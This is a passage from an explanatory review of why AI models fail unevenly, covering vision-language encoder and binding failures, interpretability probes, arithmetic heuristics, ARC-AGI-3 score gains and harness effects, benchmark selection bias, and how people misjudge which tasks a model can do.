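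People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. The researchers also sorted the questions into nine kinds of visual detail. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This is consistent with the encoder losing the detail, but nine categories are few, and some details may be hard for CLIP and hard for these models for different reasons.

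A bigger problem is that CLIP matches captions using a summary of the whole picture, while LLaVA-1.5 receives CLIP's tokens for each patch. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) compared the two systems, which share the same encoder weights, on pairs of pictures that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP chose the correct caption for both pictures in 1.9% of pairs, and LLaVA-1.5 did so in 93.2%. CLIP did worse than guessing because it chose the same caption for both pictures about 94% of the time. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary alone, it was correct on 8.7% of pairs, compared with 68.9% for a similarly trained version with patch tokens.

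Left and right were therefore missing from the summary but not from the encoder. On the pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the same comparison gave 14.0% for CLIP and 36.0% for LLaVA-1.5. The patch tokens seem to hold some of the detail that the summary lacks, but because LLaVA-1.5 still scored only 36%, the encoder may also lose some of that detail.

### Models that do worse than their own encoders

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested encoders directly and then the complete models built on them. For the point-matching tasks, they compared the encoder's activity at a marked point in one picture with its activity at four candidate points in another, and chose the candidate with the most similar activity. This needs no training. To judge which of two objects is closer, they trained a decoder to estimate depth from the encoder's activity. The table gives the percentage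 of correct answers for CLIP, for a model combining CLIP with a language model, and for that combined model when given a blank picture.

| Task | CLIP alone | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part of similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Match parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
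| Choose the closer object | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Match the style of a painting | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Find the odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most of the tasks, the model did about as well without the picture as with it. Fu and colleagues could still read the relevant information in most of the language model's layers, so it had not been lost on the way. Tuning the prompt helped little. They then retrained one component at a time on 5,000 examples of each task. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder, and it also made the model attend more to the marked points.

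The direct test was easier, however, because Fu and colleagues supplied the locations of the points and the rule for comparing them. The full model had to find the letters in the picture, work out what the question meant and compare the points itself. The gap includes failures at any of these steps, but it still shows that the encoder had kept information that could have improved the answers.

A model can both lack information and fail to use the information it has, even on a single task. In matching points between two views, DINOv2 alone scored 81.9% and CLIP scored 53.2%, so CLIP lacks detail that this method can read from DINOv2. But when DINOv2 replaced CLIP in the full model, the score was only 17.0%, because the language model used neither encoder well. Adding DINOv2's output did improve answers on the confusable pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, so a better encoder can help, but only with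 features that the rest of the model can use.

### Depth and shapes without names

Newer models have the same trouble with depth. In ordinary photographs, the lower of two objects is usually the closer one. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, made artificial scenes in which the lower object is farther away. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the closer object in only 42.8% of these scenes, although a linear probe on its activity got the order right in 99.0%. The probe was trained on other scenes, where neither height in the picture nor apparent size indicated distance.

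Zou and Marttinen then strengthened whichever order the probe read in each scene, without telling the model the correct answer. Its accuracy rose to 71.4%. So the later layers could use depth, but they normally gave more weight to the object's position in the picture. This is a shortcut like the earlier examples, except that the model is known to have already represented the feature it should have used. The method worked about as well or better on several other models, raising Qwen3-VL-32B from 45.0% to 84.4%, but it had little effect on some. Gemma-4-12B improved only from 34.0% to 37.6%, and on photographs with a misleading cue, it and a larger Gemma model got worse.

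Information can also become harder to read in later layers. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), a linear readout of depth was about 12 times less accurate in the last layer of Qwen3-VL's language model than in the first. The model could use depth when the researchers wrote a clean form of it back into the first layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that the information needed to outline objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the layers and then drops steeply. Researchers who probe only one layer may therefore conclude that information is missing when another layer has it.

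Models may leave information unused because they learn to compare things by naming them. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a shape from one picture among four shapes in another. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time with familiar shapes such as stars, but only 57.1% of the time with random squiggles. Choosing the squiggle that produced the most similar activity inside the model would have been right 86.1% of the time. When the model reasoned in words before answering, its score on squiggles fell to 37.7%, apparently because it invented descriptions that misled it.

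Shahgir and colleagues then taught the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B to call each squiggle by an unrelated name, such as "cup" or "anchor". Its score on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0%, although this training never required it to compare shapes between pictures. Training it directly on 1,000 pairs of pictures worked even better, raising its score on new squiggles to 98.7%. It also scored 99.0% on small mazes and 62.8% on the largest ones, although it had not trained on mazes. These results support Chen and colleagues' view more strongly than the drawing tests in Baby Vision did, because they better show that turning shapes into words loses detail.

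Without retraining, models can also use more of the information they already represent. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that highlighting the relevant part of a picture raised accuracy in several model families.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

A model may represent every feature in a picture but lose track of which object has which feature. A picture of a red square and a green circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a green square and a red circle. If an encoder formed its summary by adding up one code per feature, the two pictures would have the same summary:

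$$\text{red}+\text{square}+\text{green}+\text{circle} = \text{green}+\text{square}+\text{red}+\text{circle}$$

A probe could detect something red and something square in the picture, but none could determine whether the square is red. Psychologists call the task of keeping such features together the binding problem. People also make binding errors when they see a crowded display only briefly.

In 2024, Campbell, Rane and colleagues argued that this problem explains many failures of vision-language models. The models could find an object with a unique colour among many others, but when only its combination of colour and shape was unique, they did worse as the number of objects grew. They also counted objects more accurately when the objects looked different from one another.

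CLIP's confusion of left and right looks much like a binding failure, because its summary of an image includes the two objects but not their arrangement. Tangled ropes also pose a binding problem, since a model has to connect many similar-looking pieces to the right rope. Binding explains less about why models misjudged whether two lines were parallel in clinical tests, because there is little to mix up in a picture with only two lines.

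### Hazards that a probe detects and a model misses

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, reported a 53-point gap between what a language model knows and what it does. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A linear probe on the model's activity had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues got the 53 points by subtracting 45 from 98.

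The subtraction mixes two different measures. AUROC describes how well the probe ranks cases, while 45% is the share of hazards the model caught under one rule for counting a reply as a warning. That rule was also too strict, because a program searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the measured detection rate to 73%.

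Differences in writing style may have made the probe more accurate. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would classify 80% correctly and have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe classified 96% correctly, so it detected more than the source, but it is unclear how much of its accuracy came from detecting danger.

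Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model by changing its activity. The best method, which pushed the activity towards the average for detected hazards, corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of the 65 detected ones. Amplifying 20 internal features associated with hazards changed no verdicts. Basu and colleagues argue that the strict search affected the results equally before and after these changes. But the model had caught about half of the 79 "missed" hazards and only the search had missed them, so some of the 19 corrections may be changes of phrasing. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these methods don't reliably correct the model, but much weaker evidence that the model recognised the hazards it missed.

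### Adding without carrying

A model can also produce correct answers without the ability that people would use. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) examined how language models do short sums without writing out steps. It found that the models relied on many neurons that each responded to a simple pattern, rather than on a general procedure for addition. A neuron might respond to a number in a certain range, for example, and raise the probability of answers that fit that pattern. No single pattern is enough to find the answer, but together they usually favour the right one.

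In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together, these results are enough to find the exact answer. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, it must be 95, the only whole number in that range that ends in 5.

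When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It learned to produce such explanations from the many in its training text, separately from learning to add. Its explanation is therefore no evidence of how it adds, much as a correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that a model can apply the concept.

Millière and Rathkopf's warning applies here, because the model can add 36 and 59 even though it doesn't carry. But its method affects which other sums it can do. If the rough estimate is slightly off, the answer will be wrong by ten, giving 85 or 105 instead of 95. For a sum of about ten billion, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion, whereas carrying would just take more steps.

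### Fractured and entangled representations

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2025 that such piecemeal solutions are common. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, networks trained in the ordinary way tend to store one regularity in several unconnected pieces (fractured) and to mix together things that should be independent (entangled).

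Kumar and colleagues tested this on small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Some networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to reproduce the same images.

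The two kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures in very different ways. In the bred network that produced a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted the skull in ways that didn't follow its parts or symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues' extension of this result to large models is a conjecture. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing the mouth separately, but a large model has to deal with many faces, so it has much more to gain from reusable parts.

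Evidence from other networks is mixed. Coda-Forno and colleagues found separate entries for a fact and its reverse, which looks like fracture. So does GPT-4's success at the problem about Alice's siblings with some numbers but not others. But Tong and Pehlevan's richly trained networks learned a compact, general rule for sameness by gradient descent. And Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike a fully fractured model, reused the features that handle a 6 plus a 9 in quite different settings, such as working out the year of a journal volume.

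Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found evidence against entanglement. They trained networks on 11 cognitive tasks and then tried to disable one task without harming another. In one type of network, most neurons took part in both tasks, and silencing selected neurons produced no double dissociation (a score of 0.00 on their index). But when they silenced particular combinations of activity across many neurons, they could impair either task while largely sparing the other, with scores of 0.37 to 0.47. This comes close to the double dissociation Teuber asked for, with both impairments shown in the same network.

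For pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues mainly tested which examples produced similar activity, which is weaker evidence of separate computations than testing what happens after damage. Their results also don't address fracture, because a network could keep two tasks apart and still store the rule for each in several pieces.

### What each explanation predicts

These explanations predict different results when researchers test a model on a task it fails. Suppose a model can't follow one rope through a tangle. Researchers could train a simple probe to identify, from the model's representation, which pieces at each crossing belong to the same rope. They could then change the picture or retrain part of the model.

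| Explanation | Probe at the crossings | What should help | Where errors should occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder loses the detail | Fails | An enlarged view or a better encoder | Where ropes run close together |
| The detail is present but unused | Succeeds | Strengthening the signal or retraining the language model | Where another cue, such as the nearest rope end, misleads |
| Binding fails | Detects the pieces but not which belong together | A different colour for each rope | Among many similar ropes |
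| Partial heuristics replace tracing | May succeed, but changing what it reads has little effect on the answer | Training on tangles where the heuristics fail | In unusual tangles |
| The rule for tracing is fractured | Succeeds on some layouts and needs retraining for others | Training on each layout separately | After irrelevant changes, such as a new rope material |

The ActiveVision agents could already enlarge parts of the picture, but none of them ever counted the tangled loops correctly, so lost detail is unlikely to be the whole explanation for that task. Giving each rope its own colour would be an easy way to test binding without access to the model's internal activity. The probe requires that access, so outside researchers can use it only on models whose weights are public.

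## Do the gaps close as models improve?

Newer models have replaced many of those described so far, and they no longer show some of the failures. The best-documented improvement is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. People could solve every game, but all the leading models scored below 1%. In November, a model scored 100%.

### A game without instructions

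Each game in ARC-AGI-3 takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), they require only core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide.

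The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model scores

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%, and one that takes twice as many as a person scores 25%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5, so a model that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2) / 15, or 20%.

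To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used about five times the human number of actions on a level. It would stop the model in the first example after 50 actions, so that model would score zero instead of 1%. A model that scores near zero may therefore be able to solve the levels, but only slowly.

The human standard is also higher than "people could solve every game" suggests. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. *h* comes from roughly the middle of only those players who completed the level. A score of 100% therefore matches a typical successful player, who does better than the average of all ten.

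### From less than 1% to 100%

The best model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation then studied 160 games played by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they often identified what single actions did but not how the game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container first to copy the target picture. Models had shown the same weakness on the problem about Alice's siblings, which they could fail even when they could do each step.

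The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Pong. GPT-5.5 thought a game about key combinations was Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. This looks like a shallow association triggered by a loose resemblance on the screen.

The table combines scores from ARC Prize's results page with those Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. All are percentages on games that ARC Prize keeps private.

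| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the test, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* extrapolated the trend and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year, but they did so in two months.

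### What the two setups measure

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from running the same model in two setups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the setups differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long game so that they fit in the model's context window.

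A person playing under the standard rules would forget everything after each move except what they had written down, rather like H.M. with a notebook. The people who set the human standard could remember the whole game, so using the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. The standard setup shows how well a model does when it has to decide in advance what will matter later.

In the standard setup, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every level from medium up. Much of the extra reasoning in the standard setup probably repeated earlier reasoning. Even with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). At that setting there is little reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game may matter more than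 the preserved reasoning.

Constantin's title goes too far, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol received the same kind of help in July and reached only 38.3%. OpenAI apparently ran it on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games without the help, so better memory roughly tripled its score but left it far below Astra's. Constantin is right that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two setups, but the score in the standard setup alone still rose eightfold in two months.

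François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for the benchmark. Such software can supply the insight the test is meant to measure. With a program researchers designed around a few known games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but stayed at 0% on another.

A more general program, described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, did much better. It had models write each game's rules as code, test the code against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 1.5% in the official test, reached about 99% on the public games with some help from Claude Fable 5. Zeng and colleagues used Fable to rerun the games on which Opus did badly and kept the better score, and they could study the public games while designing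 their software. But they didn't change the models' weights, so the models were capable of far more than their official scores suggested. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules on its own, in a shorthand it made up.

### Clocks, floor plans and trick questions

Other gaps have narrowed more slowly. ClockBench tests whether models can read analogue clocks. When it appeared in 2025, the best model got 13.3% right. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best model at 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. The model result predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

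SimpleBench consists of written questions about everyday situations, with misleading details. In one, someone puts ice cubes in a frying pan over several minutes while frying an egg, and the test-taker has to work out how many whole cubes are left in the pan. The question includes enough numbers for a calculation, but the answer is zero because the ice melts. Nine people averaged 83.7% on the benchmark. The best model scored 41.7% in 2024, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%.

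In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 0.586, level with people. GPT-5.5, one of the leaders when the test came out in May, scored 0.362. Half of the score depends on which rooms connect. If the real plan has six connecting doorways and the model draws six, four of them correctly, the two plans together contain eight different connections and share four, so the model scores 4/8 = 0.5 on this part.

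This result is less of a milestone than it sounds. People are also far from perfect on the task, so it isn't simple by the usual standard, and the human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments. The scoring also accepts mirror images, so a plan with left and right reversed throughout can get full marks. This makes it a better test of whether a model can work out which rooms adjoin than of whether it knows which way to turn when leaving the kitchen.

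### Gaps that training can fill

One explanation of this progress is that models are weak in an area until someone trains them on it. Andrej Karpathy argued in a review of 2025 that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so abilities rise sharply around mathematics and coding and stay uneven elsewhere. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether they are right.

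The ARC tests provide exact feedback, so a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, new puzzles of that type could closely resemble ones the model has trained on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle written as a grid of digits, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The ARC tests use those colours for these digits, but the prompt didn't mention them.

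On this view, a gap lasts only until someone finds it worth closing. Clock reading should be easy to fix, because a program can draw any number of clocks and label each with the correct time. The squiggle-matching experiment also supports this view, since a little direct training made a failing model almost perfect at the task. The view would also explain why larger models barely improved on the early abilities in CoreCognition, if they weren't trained in those abilities.

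In April, the foundation concluded from this that human reasoning, unlike that of models, isn't bound by knowledge of the field, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still well out of reach. That contrast between people and models now looks overstated. Some people define even numbers correctly and then call 798 odd, so they don't apply their reasoning consistently either. And five months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in games it had never seen. This result shows efficient adaptation to new games, but it is little evidence about whether models can produce paradigm-shifting innovation.

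It is harder to say whether Astra's skill is general or comes from practice on similar games. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so practising on the 25 public games would not have been enough. Practising on thousands of invented games might have been enough, but learning many kinds of game is also a normal way for people to become good at new ones.

### Gaps that training can miss

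Closing a particular gap may not remove its cause. The developers of the Go program KataGo trained it against one way of encircling its stones, and a retrained attacker soon found another. If language models improve in the same way, each fix will leave similar weaknesses in place.

Guanghan Ning found some evidence of this with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had just quadrupled the record on ARC-AGI-3, scored 43.4 on Witness, not statistically better than Kimi K3 or Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training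 on a particular genre of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, but has not explained the model's improvement on that benchmark.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall. Ning later confirmed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects developers to train for ARC-AGI-3 first and then for a widening range of cases, as happened with coding, where models went from short exercises to competitions to real software work.

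Given that comparison with coding, the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Many narrow fixes can add up to a broad ability if each one also helps a little with similar tasks. The Witness results suggest that each fix does help, but mostly on tasks close to the training. GPT-6 Astra is a more extreme example. A month after its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, it got barely half the questions right on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which also requires only ordinary human intuition.

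### How the choice of questions exaggerates a gap

Researchers often build tests from whatever current models get wrong, as Wu and colleagues did with their impossible requests, so it is unsurprising when a new test exposes a new gap. Choosing test items this way can distort the scores.

Suppose a model always gets 800 of 1,000 simple questions right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. Its true score is 85%. A researcher asks each question once and makes a new test from the roughly 150 that the model fails, which are the 100 it always gets wrong and about 50 of the uncertain ones. The model scored 0% on these questions the first time, but if the researcher runs the same model again, it will get about 25 of the 150 right, or 17%.

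Suppose a competitor releases a model that is exactly as good, but whose failures are unrelated to the original model's. It will score about 85% on the new test. The reported score would jump from 0% to 85%, although neither model is better. Selecting questions that the original model fails can therefore exaggerate both the gap at launch and the speed at which later models close it. The effect will usually be weaker in practice, because real models learn from similar data and make many of the same mistakes.

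ARC-AGI-3 is only partly open to this objection. The technical report describes filtering the games by whether people could solve them and whether random play could win, not by whether a model failed them. But the foundation does choose whole tests based on what models can't yet do. It defines its target as the "residual gap" between AI and people, which by definition moves as AI improves, and it replaces each test as models catch up. The present test is nearly exhausted, and the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. Low initial scores on that test too would show that the foundation had found something models can't do, but not whether such things are becoming rarer.

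A failure is real even if the task was chosen because models find it hard. A score of 0.5% on games that untrained people finish in minutes is far too low to be bad luck. But searching through every possible task will turn up failures in any imperfect system, including people, as visual illusions show. A better measure of progress is how often models fail on tasks not chosen for their difficulty. When Google's researchers chose prompts for their simplicity, the top models got at least 96% right.

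### Gaps in a random landscape

How often users meet gaps depends on the size of the gaps as well as their number. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses this in a simplified setting where all possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line like a random walk, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers, but even a small step can change the answer. The model has the correct answers at randomly scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them.

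If a task *x* lies between two known points *u* and *v*, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-u)(v-x)}{v-u}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5 for a gap of length 2 and 4 × 4 / 8 = 2 for a gap of length 8. Averaged over a whole gap, the error is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans. Averaged over the walk, the span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres long. Similarly, a user's question is more likely to land in a large gap than in a small one, because large gaps take up more room. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

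The effect is even stronger when the points are scattered at random. If there are λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. The nearest known point on each side of a random question is 1/λ away on average, so the gap around the question averages 2/λ, twice the ordinary average. The expected squared error is one-sixth of that, or 1/(3λ), which is also twice the value calculated from the ordinary average gap.

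Training a better model is like adding points to the bridge. Doubling the points shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the expected error. But the longer spans are still four times as long as the shorter ones and still make up 80% of the walker's distance. When points are placed at random, the standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their average, however many points there are. Errors shrink everywhere but stay just as uneven in proportion, so users still find the model much worse at some tasks than at similar-looking ones.

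But this unevenness matters less as errors shrink. Suppose a user can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres. If the spans are 2 and 8 metres, most of the bridge is unsafe, but halving both makes all of it safe. With random gaps, the danger never disappears completely, but it falls quickly. If the average gap is 5 metres, 66% of questions land in gaps longer than 6 metres. Doubling the number of points reduces this to 31%, and doubling it again reduces it to 5%. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues could likewise fall while the proportions stay the same, because it measures unevenness in human standard deviations, not relative to the model's own average.

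Targeted training would also change the proportions. If the spans are 2 and 8 metres, adding a pylon in the middle of the longer one makes them 2, 4 and 4, and the walker's average falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6. Adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span instead lowers the average only to 6.6. A developer who knows where the large gaps are can therefore make much faster progress than one who adds data at random. This is a good reason to publish tests built from failures, even though scores on them are a poor measure of a model's overall reliability.

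A network that learns a general rule gets new cases right without having seen similar ones, as Tong and Pehlevan's richly trained networks did for sameness. Gans's account leaves this out because it treats all knowledge as isolated points with guesswork in between. It also doesn't cover cases where a model fails to use what it has learned. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% with the same weights, so a gap in its training can't explain the difference.

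## What does success on a hard task tell us about other tasks?

As gaps become rarer, users are less likely to find them by trial and have to guess where they are. Most people would guess as the geometry teacher did, that anyone who can do the hard thing can do the easy thing. Educational testing has a standard formula for this, the Rasch model. It assigns each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a correct answer is

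$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A student who has an even chance of answering a hard question correctly has θ = β for that question. The same student's chance on a question three units easier is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%.

The formula assumes that one number sums up a person's ability and that each question is equally hard for everyone. Both assumptions are roughly true of people, whose abilities tend to rise together and often build on one another. A network could fit the formula too, but with different question difficulties (β), and a user who relied on the difficulties for people would then mispredict which questions it gets right. We could also infer success on an easy task from success on a hard one if the hard task contained the easy one and the network solved the easy one as a step.

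Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of other questions from the same source right. But this doesn't justify expecting a similar score on a different kind of task.

### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) called this habit the human generalisation function and measured it with a survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logic puzzles.

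For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how the other would be answered. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, has little effect on what people expect in arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs where an answer would change people's beliefs, and later used it to predict those beliefs. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

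These inferences often misled people about Llama 2 70B. Participants who saw it correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a simple sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of who was playing where in one football match but failed on an almost identical question about another.

A more capable model can do worse in practice because users assume that a model that succeeds on a hard task can also do simpler ones. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of problem. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model makes no mistakes, because the user gives it only arithmetic.

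Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

$$\ell = y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *b* is the expected chance of a correct answer, *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and α sets how much wrong answers count. They averaged this over many questions and divided by the highest possible total. With α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α = 99, which represents a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, came first with 0.392.

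The reversal is less alarming than it sounds. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and it does not reward GPT-4 for getting fewer wrong. Both scores imply that, on those questions, people would have put the model's chance of being right at just over 60%. People were therefore poor at predicting either model's errors, and the difference of 0.013 between the scores is too small to support a strong conclusion.

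### Human difficulty as a guide to AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect a model to find the same problems hard that people do. They gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how many people failed each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems people find hard, although their expectations fell with difficulty only half as steeply as when they predicted a person's answers. They also lowered their expectations most after it failed an easy problem and raised them most after it solved a hard one, which would be correct for a student under the Rasch model.

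In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose between a person and an AI to solve a problem, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to choose the person for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and seemed to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, but the result suggests that a humanlike appearance encourages people to infer success on easy problems from success on hard ones.

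The same habit can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers were equally useless, but some were close to the topic, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were about something unrelated, such as baby food. Parents who saw the unrelated answers were less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot (39% against 49%), although most of its answers are good.

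Experience corrects such expectations only slowly. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions and estimated how another player had done. Without feedback, participants thought an AI had beaten them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics than a person's. Even after many rounds of feedback, they rated accurate AI players about 0.6 questions higher than human players who were about equally good. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a 2026 study of 162 users, suggests why. People's opinions of a model changed according to whether it met their expectations, not how well they had done the tasks with it.

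### Does training on easy problems help with hard ones?

If easy and hard problems drew on the same skills in a network, improvement on one kind should carry over to the other. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested one direction. They measured a model's accuracy on hard questions after it had received easy examples, hard examples or none, and calculated the "supervision gap recovered":

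$$\text{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{None}}{\text{Hard}-\text{None}}$$

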